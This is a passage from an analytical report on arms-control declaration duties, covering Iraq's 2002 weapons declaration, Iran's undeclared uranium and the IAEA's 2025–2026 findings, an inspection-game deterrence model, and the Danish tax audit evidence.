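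An unsigned paper, which probably came from Britain's mission to the UN, suggested not relying on paragraph 4. It argued that the Council had already found Iraq guilty in paragraph 1 and given it a suspended sentence in paragraph 2, so the only question was whether Iraq had wasted its last chance. A false declaration would be evidence that it had, and the meaning of "and" in paragraph 4 would not matter. Someone in Blair's office wrote on the paper: "Is this, tho' a hidden trigger?" Britain and the United States had assured the Council that the resolution contained no hidden triggers.

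### Judging 12,000 pages

On 16 December Blair told Bush that the declaration was "patently false" and that they now needed proof. Two days later British intelligence reported that Iraq had made no serious attempt to answer the questions inspectors had left open in 1999. But nobody can be sure that something is missing from a declaration this long until somebody has read all of it, and the British analysts had not yet read all the Arabic. They listed as missing an Iraqi air force document on the use of chemical bombs in the 1980s, which Iraqi officials had once taken back from an inspector. The next day Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had supplied new information about that document.

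In his briefing on 19 December, Blix said Iraq had provided little significant new information about its banned programmes and little new evidence for its claims. Iraq had also left out information on imports of growth media, which had helped to expose its biological programme in 1995. Several governments had told the Council they had convincing evidence of banned weapons, but UNMOVIC could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's denial that it had any. Mohamed ElBaradei, for the IAEA, said the nuclear part of the declaration matched what the agency knew about Iraq's work before 1991 but did not resolve the remaining questions about weapon design and centrifuges. In January he reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

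Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, was much harsher. He told reporters on 19 December that the declaration contained a "pattern of systematic holes and gaps", and that its omissions were another material breach. He proposed more inspections, interviews with scientists outside Iraq and consultations with allies. According to a memoir by the Pentagon official Douglas Feith, Bush had been wary of the phrase "material breach" the day before, because he worried that people would expect military action and start arguing about whether the breach justified a war.

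Powell also complained that Iraq had not accounted for the high-strength aluminium tubes it had bought, which the US government thought were for centrifuges. Yet Blix told the Council the same day that Iraq had given new information about a short-range rocket made from aluminium tubes. Powell could reasonably doubt that explanation, but his doubt would not show that Iraq had omitted anything.

In January 2003 inspectors found about a dozen undeclared empty rocket warheads, designed for chemical agents, at an ammunition depot southwest of Baghdad. Iraq said it had overlooked them since 1991. Blix noted that the bunker was fairly new, so somebody must have moved the warheads there in the past few years. Failing to declare them was a material breach if any omission counted as one. But the United States and Britain did not rest their case on this omission and kept looking for stronger evidence.

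They had not found it by March, and they could not win enough support in the Council for a second resolution authorising war. Goldsmith advised on 7 March that there was a "reasonable case" that force would be lawful without one, and on 13 March that this was the better view of the law. That view depended on strong evidence that Iraq had broken Resolution 1441. On 14 March Goldsmith's office asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further material breaches. Blair's private secretary replied the next day that this was the prime minister's "unequivocal view", and cited both false statements or omissions and failure to cooperate. Because Blair relied on both, he did not have to decide whether the "and" between them in the resolution meant that both were required.

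The Iraq Inquiry concluded that senior ministers should have considered the question on the basis of formal advice and reported to the cabinet before the cabinet endorsed the policy. Britain had told the Council in November that any further breach would return there for discussion. Blair made the judgement on which Britain's legal case depended, although Fleischhauer had said that no single government should make that kind of judgement.

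### What was false in the declaration

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country and interviewed captured officials. In its main report, published in 2004 under Charles Duelfer, it said it had found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had apparently destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. It also judged that Saddam had wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended. That intention, if he had it, did not make his denial of existing weapons false.

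The main statements and omissions in the 2002 declaration now look like this:

| Subject | What Iraq declared or left out | What the evidence shows | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | It had none | No stockpiles, but old munitions from before 1991 were still scattered around the country | True in substance, but Iraq could not prove it |
| Nuclear weapons | It had no active programme | The survey group found that the programme ended in 1991 | True, but hard to prove |
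| Aluminium tubes | They were for rockets | The survey group accepted this explanation | True |
| Growth media | Iraq left out a table of imports | The table had been in an earlier version of the same document | False by omission |
| Long-range missiles | Iraq left out some designs | The survey group found plans for ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres | False by omission |
| Anthrax | Iraq had destroyed its stock at Al Hakam | Scientists said they had dumped some of it elsewhere | False about the place, apparently true about the destruction |
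| VX, a nerve agent | Iraq had never put it into weapons | An American laboratory reported traces on missile fragments, but French and Swiss tests did not settle the matter | Disputed |
| Weapons destroyed in 1991 | Iraq gave figures for them | Few records survived | Quantities still uncertain |

Iraq's omission of growth media imports is the best evidence of deliberate concealment. In January 2003 Blix told the Council that Iraq had resubmitted a 1999 document without the table showing about 650 kilograms of these imports. The pages had been renumbered, so the omission did not look like a photocopying accident. Someone had edited the declaration, and inspectors could prove it by comparing the two Iraqi documents. But the omission did not show that Iraq still had biological weapons. By the British test, it was strong evidence of bad faith, but it concerned a minor point.

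Some of the omissions that governments alleged in Iraq's declaration were not omissions. The intelligence behind the allegations was wrong or lacked later support. British intelligence faulted Iraq for not mentioning mobile factories for biological agents. That claim came largely from an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, who later admitted making it up, and the survey group found no such factories. British analysts also noted that Iraq had not addressed whether it had sought uranium in Africa, but the survey group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

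A different mistake was to assume that weapons existed because Iraq had not accounted for them. Straw told the cabinet that Iraq had not accounted for 360 tonnes of chemical agent, 3,000 tonnes of ingredients and 30,000 munitions. These gaps came from missing records and were good reasons to ask more questions, but Blix warned the Council in February 2003 against assuming that unaccounted-for weapons existed.

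Iraq's denial was also poor evidence, because a government would have declared that it had no weapons whether or not it was hiding some. British officials treated the lack of weapons finds as a sign of successful concealment. In November 2002 they received a second-hand report that Saddam had ordered his officials to give inspectors no grounds for complaint. The Iraq Inquiry found that British officials read this as part of a plan to hide weapons, and apparently never considered that he might have meant to cooperate.

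### The cheater's dilemma

Iraq's problem in 2002 began with how it had disarmed. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons, without inspectors present and with few records. This brought Iraq closer to obeying the ban, but its declarations were still false. In March 1992 it admitted some of the destruction. Inspectors asked for proof, but Iraq had thrown most of it away.

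*Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, describes the choice Iraq then faced. Admitting that it had lied would confirm that it could not be trusted and invite punishment for the original offence. If it kept denying, inspectors would keep finding contradictions and the punishment would continue. Confessing made sense only if other governments would believe the confession was complete and ease the punishment in return.

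Iraq had little reason to expect either. When it disclosed much more about its weapons programmes in August 1995, it also revealed how thoroughly it had deceived inspectors for four years. The inspectors became more suspicious, and sanctions stayed in place. A 1998 US law supported removing Saddam from power, so he could doubt that even a perfect declaration would satisfy the US government.

Braut-Hegghammer also argues that Saddam's government had trouble controlling its own officials. People who had hidden documents or equipment on earlier orders had reason to fear punishment if they now revealed them. For example, the Iraq Survey Group reported that scientists had dumped some of the anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and were afraid to tell him. Iraq's leaders may therefore not have known enough to give inspectors an accurate account.

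Saddam may instead have wanted to keep Iran guessing about whether he still had weapons. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had feared Iran. But a bluff is hard to reconcile with the 12,000 pages in which Iraq denied having any weapons, unless he expected Iran not to believe them. Fear of Iran may have made Saddam less willing to disclose everything, and the earlier lies made his disclosures harder to believe.

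Even truthful entries in the 2002 declaration could hurt Iraq. Iraq disclosed that a version of its Al Samoud missile had flown farther than the permitted 150 kilometres in tests. Blix ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, and it had destroyed dozens by the time the invasion began in March 2003.

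## Iran: from unexplained uranium to a report to the Security Council

In early 2003, IAEA inspectors began work at Natanz, an Iranian enrichment plant that an exile group had revealed the previous August. Keeping the plant secret was not clearly a breach, because the old version of Code 3.1 still applied to Iran. The inspectors had a firmer case over undeclared nuclear material. By November 2003 they had established that Iran had failed to report importing natural uranium in 1991, testing centrifuges with uranium gas at a workshop in Tehran, and separating a small amount of plutonium. Iran had at first denied using any nuclear material at the workshop.

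The Board waited nearly two more years, while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran. On 24 September 2005 it voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance, mostly for things Iran had failed to report. On 4 February 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report the case to the Security Council, with Russia and China in favour. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council required Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and cooperate with the IAEA, and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when Iran did not.

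In 2015 Iran and six world powers made a deal that lifted those sanctions in return for limits on enrichment. That December the Board also closed its consideration of Iran's past nuclear work, and Iran still relies on that decision.

### Turquzabad

Early in 2018, Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from a building in Tehran. In September, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran was also hiding nuclear equipment and material at a warehouse in Tehran's Turquzabad district. From early November, commercial satellite images showed that somebody was scraping and landscaping the ground there. In January 2019, the IAEA asked Iran whether it had stored nuclear material at the site, and Iran replied that there was none. Inspectors took samples in February.

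The IAEA reported in May 2022 that the samples contained man-made particles of natural uranium, meaning that someone had chemically processed the uranium. Its composition suggested conversion, the step that turns uranium concentrate into other compounds, including the gas that centrifuges enrich. Further analysis found slightly depleted particles, and enriched ones containing uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors and is almost absent from nature.

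Inspectors had found similar altered particles in Iran years earlier, on centrifuge parts bought abroad. The enriched particles may therefore have come from second-hand equipment, so they do not show that Iran had secretly enriched uranium. If they did come from such equipment, Iran would have to explain why it was at a warehouse where Iran denied any nuclear activity.

Iran's first explanation covered only the natural uranium. Inspectors tested it by taking samples at two declared uranium plants, and in November 2020 the IAEA rejected it as not technically credible. In 2022 Iran suggested that a third party had sabotaged the site by contaminating it, but offered no evidence. Its fullest answer is in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). There, Iran described Turquzabad as an industrial area with warehouses for detergents, food, tyres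 and scrap. It said a tenant had altered the ground at the landlord's request, and that its security services had recently found clues pointing to sabotage.

Sabotage is conceivable, because Netanyahu had named the site five months before the sampling, Israeli agents had already operated in Tehran, and Iran says that nobody installed cameras at the site until the media had mentioned it. But a saboteur would have had to plant several different kinds of uranium, and planted uranium would not explain what happened to the shipping containers there.

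Satellite images showed containers moving in and out from 2010 to 2018. The IAEA thinks some left intact in 2018 for an unknown place. In 2022 Iran said it could not identify where the containers had gone after their removal. In August 2023 it said workers had dismantled them all at the site, and promised details of where the pieces went. The IAEA was still waiting for those details in February 2025.

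### Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian

In the summer of 2019 the IAEA asked Iran about other suspected nuclear work and sent photographs with its questions. Iran did not answer. In January 2020 it refused to let inspectors visit two of the suspected sites, Varamin and Marivan. It allowed the visits after agreeing a joint statement with the IAEA that August, and inspectors found man-made uranium at both sites.

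The IAEA believes that Varamin was a pilot plant that processed uranium ore between 1999 and 2003, converted it into uranium oxide and made laboratory amounts of the compounds needed for enrichment. Iran offered no explanation until March 2022, when it said that the site had produced sodium sulphate, a salt used in detergents. Neither the samples nor satellite images from those years supported this. Iran later replied that failing to find sodium sulphate does not prove that nobody made it there. That is true, but making sodium sulphate would not explain the processed uranium.

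Most of the buildings at Varamin were demolished in 2004. The IAEA believes that workers first sorted the equipment by how contaminated it was and whether Iran considered it essential, then shipped it out in 13 containers, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). The IAEA has indications that containers from Varamin were taken to Turquzabad. Iran objects that this rests on a single poor satellite image, but the IAEA also relies on the samples. Varamin cannot account for the enriched particles at Turquzabad, so the IAEA concluded that they came from another place, which it has not identified.

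Marivan, near Abadeh, was an explosives test site with a support area nearby. The IAEA assesses that Iran carried out explosive tests there in 2003. According to Albright and colleagues, four of these tests used full-scale hemispherical implosion systems, which arrange explosives to squeeze the core of a bomb. The IAEA also thinks Iran was preparing a test with nuclear material, but it has no information that the test took place.

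Iran's account of Marivan kept changing. In 2021 it said that a foreign organisation had run a mine there until 1994, that the area was then abandoned, and that the bunkers had sheltered a bomb disposal unit. Satellite images contradicted the claim of abandonment, and the foreign government saw no link between its work and the uranium. In 2022 Iran suggested sabotage and called the IAEA's photographs of the bunkers fabricated, although they matched what inspectors had seen on their visit.

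Demolition of the support buildings began in July 2019, immediately after the IAEA told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad. Iran said in 2022 that a private buyer had torn the buildings down for the metal, but in 2025 it blamed scavengers.

In 2023, however, Iran said that the depleted uranium particles at Marivan might have come from the miners' laboratory instruments and equipment. The IAEA called this "a possible explanation" and dropped its questions about the particles, The National (2023) reported. The IAEA did not change its view of the explosives work.

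Inspectors took no new samples at Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran, after their visit in June 2004, because bulldozers had levelled the site in 2003 and 2004. Iran's defence, published in Iran Watch's *Explanatory Note* (2022), is that samples from that visit showed no contamination, but Albright and colleagues write that the clearance had made sampling impossible. Even a clean result would mean little, because the site had been levelled.

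The IAEA concluded in January 2022 that at least one of ten discs of natural uranium metal had been drilled at Lavisan-Shian in 2003, and that the flakes had been chemically processed at least twice. Iran had declared none of this. Inspectors did not find the drilled disc among those stored at a declared laboratory, but they could not rule out that it had been melted and recast. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA assessed in 2025 that the metal went into neutron sources, which help to start the chain reaction in a bomb.

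At the same time the IAEA told Iran that the issue was "no longer outstanding". It later explained that further efforts were unlikely to succeed, because Iran had provided so little information, the site was gone and nearly two decades had passed. Iran now cites the closure in its defence, although Iran's failure to provide more information was one of the reasons for it.

### Uranium missing from the accounts

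Inspectors also found a discrepancy in Iran's nuclear accounts. Between 1995 and 2000, scientists at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran made uranium metal in experiments that Iran did not declare at the time. Iran declared the leftover material in 2003 and 2004, during the first investigation. In 2022, at a plant in Isfahan, Iran dissolved waste and metal from the laboratory. This let inspectors measure the uranium, and the amount did not match the 302.7 kilograms Iran had declared.

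Iran corrected the Isfahan plant's accounts in February 2024, and they then balanced. But the correction meant that the laboratory's waste had contained less uranium than Iran had declared twenty years earlier, so some of the uranium that went into the experiments must have gone somewhere else. The IAEA told Iran in May 2024 that measurement error could not explain the gap, and a few months later that the gap was larger than it had first thought. In October Iran said the calculation was wrong and the Isfahan accounts needed revising again.

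Iran's main answer is that the material has been under IAEA seal since 2003, but the seal can only rule out removals after that date. The IAEA assesses that the metal drilled at Lavisan-Shian came from these experiments. If so, the declaration Iran made to settle the first investigation was false.

### What the Board found in June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time. Nineteen members voted in favour, three (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) voted against, and 11 abstained.

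In paragraph 3 of the resolution, the IAEA Board based its finding of non-compliance on Iran's many failures since 2019 to provide "full and timely cooperation regarding undeclared nuclear material and activities", not directly on the false declarations. The omissions appear only in the preamble, where the Board notes the Director General's conclusion that Iran did not declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. In 2005, the Board had based its finding of non-compliance on the unreported work itself.

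The Board did not explain this choice, but a failure to cooperate was easier to prove. The IAEA had unanswered letters to Iran, dated refusals of access, and Iranian explanations that the agency had tested and rejected. These failures also began in 2019, so Iran could not argue that the Board had closed the matter in 2015. North Korea's refusal of an inspection in 1993 had also given the Board a breach that was easier to prove.

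In paragraph 4 the Board found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. This finding concerns what inspectors could check and requires no evidence of diversion. In paragraph 5 the Board added that the IAEA's inability to give assurance that Iran's programme was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council. In paragraph 6 it postponed the formal report to the Council.

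The Board referred to an "undeclared, structured programme" that ran until the early 2000s, but it did not find that Iran was building a nuclear weapon. Albright and colleagues think this phrase understates the Amad Plan, a crash programme to build nuclear weapons, and they argue that weapons work continued on a smaller scale afterwards. Iran quotes a different conclusion from the same IAEA assessment, that inspectors had no credible indications of such a programme continuing today.

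Iran argued that the Board had closed these matters in 2015, but that decision could not release Iran from declaring material it still held or from answering questions about evidence that emerged later. Iran also complained that the accusations came from Israel, an enemy that sabotages its facilities and assassinates its scientists. That is a good reason to be cautious about the photographs and documents behind the claims of explosives tests, but a weaker reason to doubt the particles, which inspectors collected themselves, or the satellite images, which anyone could buy.

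Iran also protested that the IAEA was again raising two sites it had stopped asking about. The complaint has some merit. UN News (2025) reported that in June 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, still listed Marivan among the sites whose particles Iran had not credibly explained, two years after the IAEA had accepted a possible explanation. The resolution itself demanded explanations for only two sites.

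Finally, Iran called the amounts small and the events old. The ten discs weighed about 10 kilograms in total, a thousandth of the IAEA's significant quantity for natural uranium and far less than the uranium metal South Korea had failed to report. Because the Board had been lenient towards South Korea, a finding against Iran based on weight alone would have been hard to justify. But South Korea eventually corrected its reports and cooperated, and there was no sign that it had used the metal in bomb components. The IAEA also could not say whether Iran's missing material had been used up, mixed into declared stocks or was still hidden.

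The IAEA's assessment also cited conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. This evidence damaged Iran's claim of good faith.

### The strikes and the plant at Isfahan

Iran responded to the vote by promising a new enrichment plant and better centrifuges, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*. The same day, 12 June, it declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors.

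The IAEA described what followed in a June 2026 report. On 2 July 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. On 20 November, the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium stockpile, including its location, and that same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

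In February 2026 the IAEA asked again to inspect the Isfahan plant. Iran answered that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks". The IAEA could not check this claim because it did not know exactly where the plant was. It offered to start by examining the design information at Iran's atomic energy headquarters in Tehran. Ten days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

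Nine months on, inspectors had still not seen the plant. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA told its members on 13 November that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan that was targeted in 2025. In February 2026 the IAEA noticed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels there, where Iran had stored enriched uranium before the war.

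Besides the old questions about kilograms of natural uranium, there are now questions about the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% that the IAEA estimates Iran had when the first strikes began. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, a Reuters story, reports that this would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but nobody outside Iran has been able to verify this.

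### Seven and a half years

The Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The remaining member could not vote because it was behind on its payments, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

The second case took much longer than the first:

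| Step | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Site becomes public | August 2002 (Natanz) | September 2018 (Turquzabad) |
| First samples | Spring 2003 | February 2019 |
| Finding of non-compliance | 24 September 2005 | 12 June 2025 |
| Vote to report to the Security Council | 4 February 2006 | 9 September 2026 |
| First samples to finding | About two and a half years | More than six years |
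| Finding to report | Just over four months | Almost 15 months |

Most of the delay came after the laboratory results, as the IAEA asked questions and Iran gave partial answers and was given more chances to cooperate. Iran had the first results from Turquzabad by July 2019, and those from Varamin and Marivan by January 2021. The IAEA and Iran agreed joint statements in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and the Board, before making a finding, passed five resolutions urging Iran to cooperate.

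Patience helped inspectors get into Varamin and Marivan through the first joint statement, and the question about particles at Marivan was settled in 2023. But the delay also gave Iran time to remove evidence. The bunkers at Marivan were demolished after the inspectors' visit, and Albright and colleagues note that inspectors had not been able to enter the control bunker. The uranium particles outlasted the other evidence, and inspectors could still find them at Varamin about 17 years after the plant closed.

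### What the finding changed

In 2006 the Board's report led to sanctions because Russia and China were willing to let the Security Council act. In 2026 both opposed the report, and either can veto a resolution. In a joint statement with Iran they called the referral politicised and said it "lacks a legal basis". The legal objection is weak, since the IAEA Statute requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds. The Board arguably should have reported Iran sooner.

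The Council also had little left to impose, because the old UN sanctions had already returned in September 2025 under a separate procedure in the 2015 deal. Any party to the deal could complain that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments, and the sanctions would come back unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany therefore did not need a finding from the IAEA Board. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return, but they can obstruct enforcement. Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, reports that they reject the legitimacy of the committee that oversees the sanctions and have effectively blocked its work.

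Albright and colleagues had argued for a referral on other grounds. They write that after the Board's 2005 finding, member states gave the IAEA more resources and information, and the investigation intensified. But Iran stopped applying its additional protocol in February 2006, the month the Board reported it to the Security Council, so inspectors lost some access as their mandate grew.

The same thing may have happened again, though the bombing makes it hard to tell. Inspectors know far less about Iran's uranium than they did before June 2025, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement on the day of a Board resolution. But Iran had not explained Varamin or Turquzabad in the years when the Board was holding back. The Israeli attack began the day after the finding, but an operation on that scale takes much longer than a day to prepare, so the timing doesn't show that the finding caused it.

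The finding gave other governments an official conclusion they could cite without having to prove that Iran wanted a bomb. More members supported the report in 2026 than had supported the finding in 2025, even after two rounds of attacks on Iran by two countries that were among its accusers or allied with them. The Council also took up the case. At a meeting in October, Grossi called access "Iran's legal obligation" and asked for it immediately, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran did not open the bombed sites.

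### Reporting sites under threat of attack

Iran's current defence is quite different from its old denials. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, later said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

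This argument has force. Iran had declared the attacked facilities, and inspectors had visited them. IAEA member states have resolved that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, and Grossi repeated the point on the first day of the bombing. If Iran now reported where its surviving enriched uranium was, the report could be used as a target list, even if the IAEA kept it confidential. Inspectors entering a bombed tunnel would also be in danger.

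The safeguards agreement has no exception for this, and the IAEA insists that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. General international law excuses a state when an outside force makes performance materially impossible, but not when it merely makes performance harder or more dangerous. Iran's word "impracticable" falls short of material impossibility. A state can also plead necessity if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. This plea fits Iran's position better, but a state has to make it separately for each thing it withholds.

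For the location of the surviving uranium, the plea is at its most plausible. It is much harder to make for the rest:

- Iran could have let inspectors examine the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran.
- Ten declared facilities besides the three Bushehr units escaped damage in June 2025, yet in the months before the June 2026 report, inspectors got into none of them.
- An honest account of Varamin would describe a plant that closed in 2003 and would give an attacker nothing to bomb.

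For years before the first strike, Iran had refused to give that account. The danger may justify some of Iran's silence since June 2025, but it does not excuse the failures on which the Board based its finding.

The bombing began a day after Iran declared the plant at Isfahan, but this timing gives little reason to think that declaring a plant invites an attack. The IAEA still does not know the plant's exact location, so the declaration could hardly have given anyone its coordinates.

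President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that Grossi had already argued that an interim deal between Iran and the United States required access for inspectors, while Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. By then inspectors had been shut out of the bombed sites for 17 months.

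## Does the duty deter? A model and the evidence

Iran left uranium out of its declarations for years despite a duty to report it. A case like this can't show whether such duties generally deter cheating, because a government that decides against a secret programme leaves nothing for inspectors to find. A simple calculation can show how much a duty to declare adds to the risk a cheater faces, and tax audits and whaling archives offer some evidence of how people actually behave.

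### What the duty adds to the risk

Under the imaginary treaty banning a poison, a government is deciding whether to build a secret workshop and leave it off its list of sites. Five numbers determine what it risks:

- *d* is the chance that a discrepancy surfaces because evidence of the workshop reaches inspectors.
- *s* is the chance that this evidence then proves the forbidden act, making the poison.
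- *f* is the chance that it proves at least a false declaration.
- *Ls* is the penalty for making the poison.
- *Lf* is the penalty for a false declaration alone.

If the treaty bans the poison but requires no list, the expected penalty is

> *d* × *s* × *Ls*

If it also requires a list, the expected penalty is

> *d* × [*s* × *Ls* + (*f* − *s*) × *Lf*]

The term *f* − *s* is the chance that inspectors can prove the list false but cannot prove that anyone made poison. With the invented values *d* = 0.3, *s* = 0.2, *f* = 0.9, *Ls* = 100 and *Lf* = 40, the ban alone gives an expected penalty of 0.3 × 20 = 6. Adding the duty more than doubles it, to 0.3 × (20 + 28) = 14.4. But if the penalty for a false declaration is only 5, the total is 0.3 × (20 + 3.5), or about 7.

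A government that values the workshop at 10 would therefore build it under the ban alone, and would still build it if the penalty for a false list were 5. That penalty would have to be above about 19 to deter the government.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Proof of the forbidden act also proves that the list was false, and the government then pays only the larger penalty.
- The government knows the chances and compares its average loss with its gain.
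- Penalties always follow proof.
- Honest governments never pay a penalty.
- The duty does not change *d* or *s*.

The last assumption is probably wrong, because a declaration gives inspectors something specific to contradict. North Korea's claim of a single plutonium separation is an example. Suppose the duty raises *d* from 0.3 to 0.5:

| Penalty for a false declaration alone | Expected penalty if *d* stays at 0.3 | Expected penalty if *d* rises to 0.5 |
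|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 40 | 14 | 24 |

Even with no penalty for a false declaration, the extra evidence raises the expected penalty from 6 to 10, a bigger increase than the weak penalty produces at the old *d*. So a duty to declare can deter cheating even if governments barely punish false reports, provided the reports help inspectors find the workshop.

The duty could also lower *d*, because time inspectors spend checking a list is time they can't spend looking elsewhere. In the example with the strong penalty, the duty would make cheating less risky overall if it lowered *d* below 0.125.

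It could lower *s* too. Governments that can easily prove a false declaration may stop investigating the poison, much as prosecutors convicted Al Capone of tax evasion instead of his more serious crimes. If they always pursued only the lesser charge, with its penalty of 5, the expected penalty would be 0.3 × 0.9 × 5 = 1.35, compared with 6 under the ban alone, so the duty would weaken deterrence.

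### Inspection games

Mathematicians have studied this kind of decision since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on it. They call it an inspection game because the inspector and the inspected party each choose with the other's likely choice in mind. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) begins with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger who cares only about money will buy a ticket only if the fare is no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of a check. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors would have to check one passenger in 20.

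For arms control, suppose that a state gains *g* if its violation goes undetected, and loses *b* if inspectors detect it. It obeys the treaty if the chance of detection is greater than

> *g* / (*g* + *b*)

With a gain of 20 and a penalty of 100, the chance of proving the forbidden act has to be above one in six to deter cheating. In the poison example, inspectors have only a 6% chance of proving it, so the state cheats and makes an average profit of 12.8. Suppose the treaty adds a duty to declare, with a penalty of 40, and a state whose list proves false also loses the workshop. The state then has a 6% chance of losing 100, a 21% chance of losing 40, and a 73% chance of gaining 20. Its average profit falls to 0.2, so it is almost indifferent between cheating and obeying.

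Avenhaus then allows for false alarms, which harm honest states and so reduce the advantage of honesty. If an honest government in the poison example had a 10% chance of losing 40 to a false finding, it would lose 4 on average. Cheating would then leave it only 10.4 worse off than honesty, instead of 14.4.

If the state always obeyed, verification would produce nothing except an occasional embarrassing false alarm, so the inspector would be tempted to stop. But once the inspector stopped, the state would cheat. So when both sides choose at the same time, the state cheats some of the time.

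Avenhaus describes a solution called inspector leadership. The inspector announces in advance that it will always verify and how readily it will raise an alarm, and it has to make this promise believable. It picks the lowest rate of false alarms at which the state gains nothing by cheating, and the state then obeys. This supports fixing in advance how large a discrepancy leads to a finding. The IAEA Board judges each case when it arises, without making such a promise.

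The timing of inspections also affects how large a penalty is needed to deter a violation. Suppose that the gain from a violation grows steadily through the year, and that a thorough inspection in December always finds it. If inspectors never come earlier, the penalty has to exceed a full year's gain to deter the state. Adding an equally thorough inspection at midyear, on a date the state can foresee, halves the penalty needed. If the added inspection instead comes on a random date, and the state can't tell whether it has already happened, the formulas in Avenhaus imply that a penalty of about 37% of the year's gain is enough. An annual declaration with spot checks at unpredictable times would work similarly.

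*Compliance Quantified* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) applies these methods to checking the data that states report under arms control and environmental agreements. The mathematics is sound, but it requires numbers that nobody knows, such as how much a bomb is worth to a government and how likely that government thinks it is to be discovered.

### Danish taxpayers

Tax authorities receive millions of declarations each year and can audit a random sample to find out how many were false, whereas arms inspectors have to guess.

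Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) report an experiment of this kind in Denmark in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*. They selected a representative sample of 42,784 taxpayers, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010). In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters warning of an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

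Danish employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax authority, whose computers compare their figures with the taxpayer's return. The auditors found evasion of between 0.2% and 0.9% on income that these third parties reported, and substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported, such as the earnings of many self-employed people. The warning letters led people to report more of this second kind of income but had no significant effect on income that third parties reported, where there was little evasion to deter.

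Kleven and colleagues concluded that Danes evade little tax mainly because most of them can't get away with it, and that moral reluctance matters less. The random letters are the strongest evidence that fear of detection changes behaviour. The comparison between the two kinds of income is weaker evidence, since a plumber with his own business may differ from a salaried clerk in other ways. But the gap is so wide that differences in character are unlikely to explain most of it.

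The experiment mainly supports the part of the model about *d*. People report honestly when they expect a discrepancy to surface. The experiment is poor evidence on whether a separate penalty for false reports adds any deterrence, because understating income is itself the tax offence, which makes *s* and *f* nearly equal.

A treaty body would also struggle to copy the Danish system. Danish employers report every wage each year in a standard form, and few have a reason to hide what they paid. The nearest equivalents in arms control are the records of foreign suppliers and customs offices, but inspectors in Iraq got these years late and only by asking.

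### Soviet whaling reports

The whaling treaty of 1946 relied almost entirely on reports that nobody else checked. Fifteen countries signed it, and the International Whaling Commission (IWC) set limits on the catch. Whalers had to tell a statistical bureau the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales they killed.

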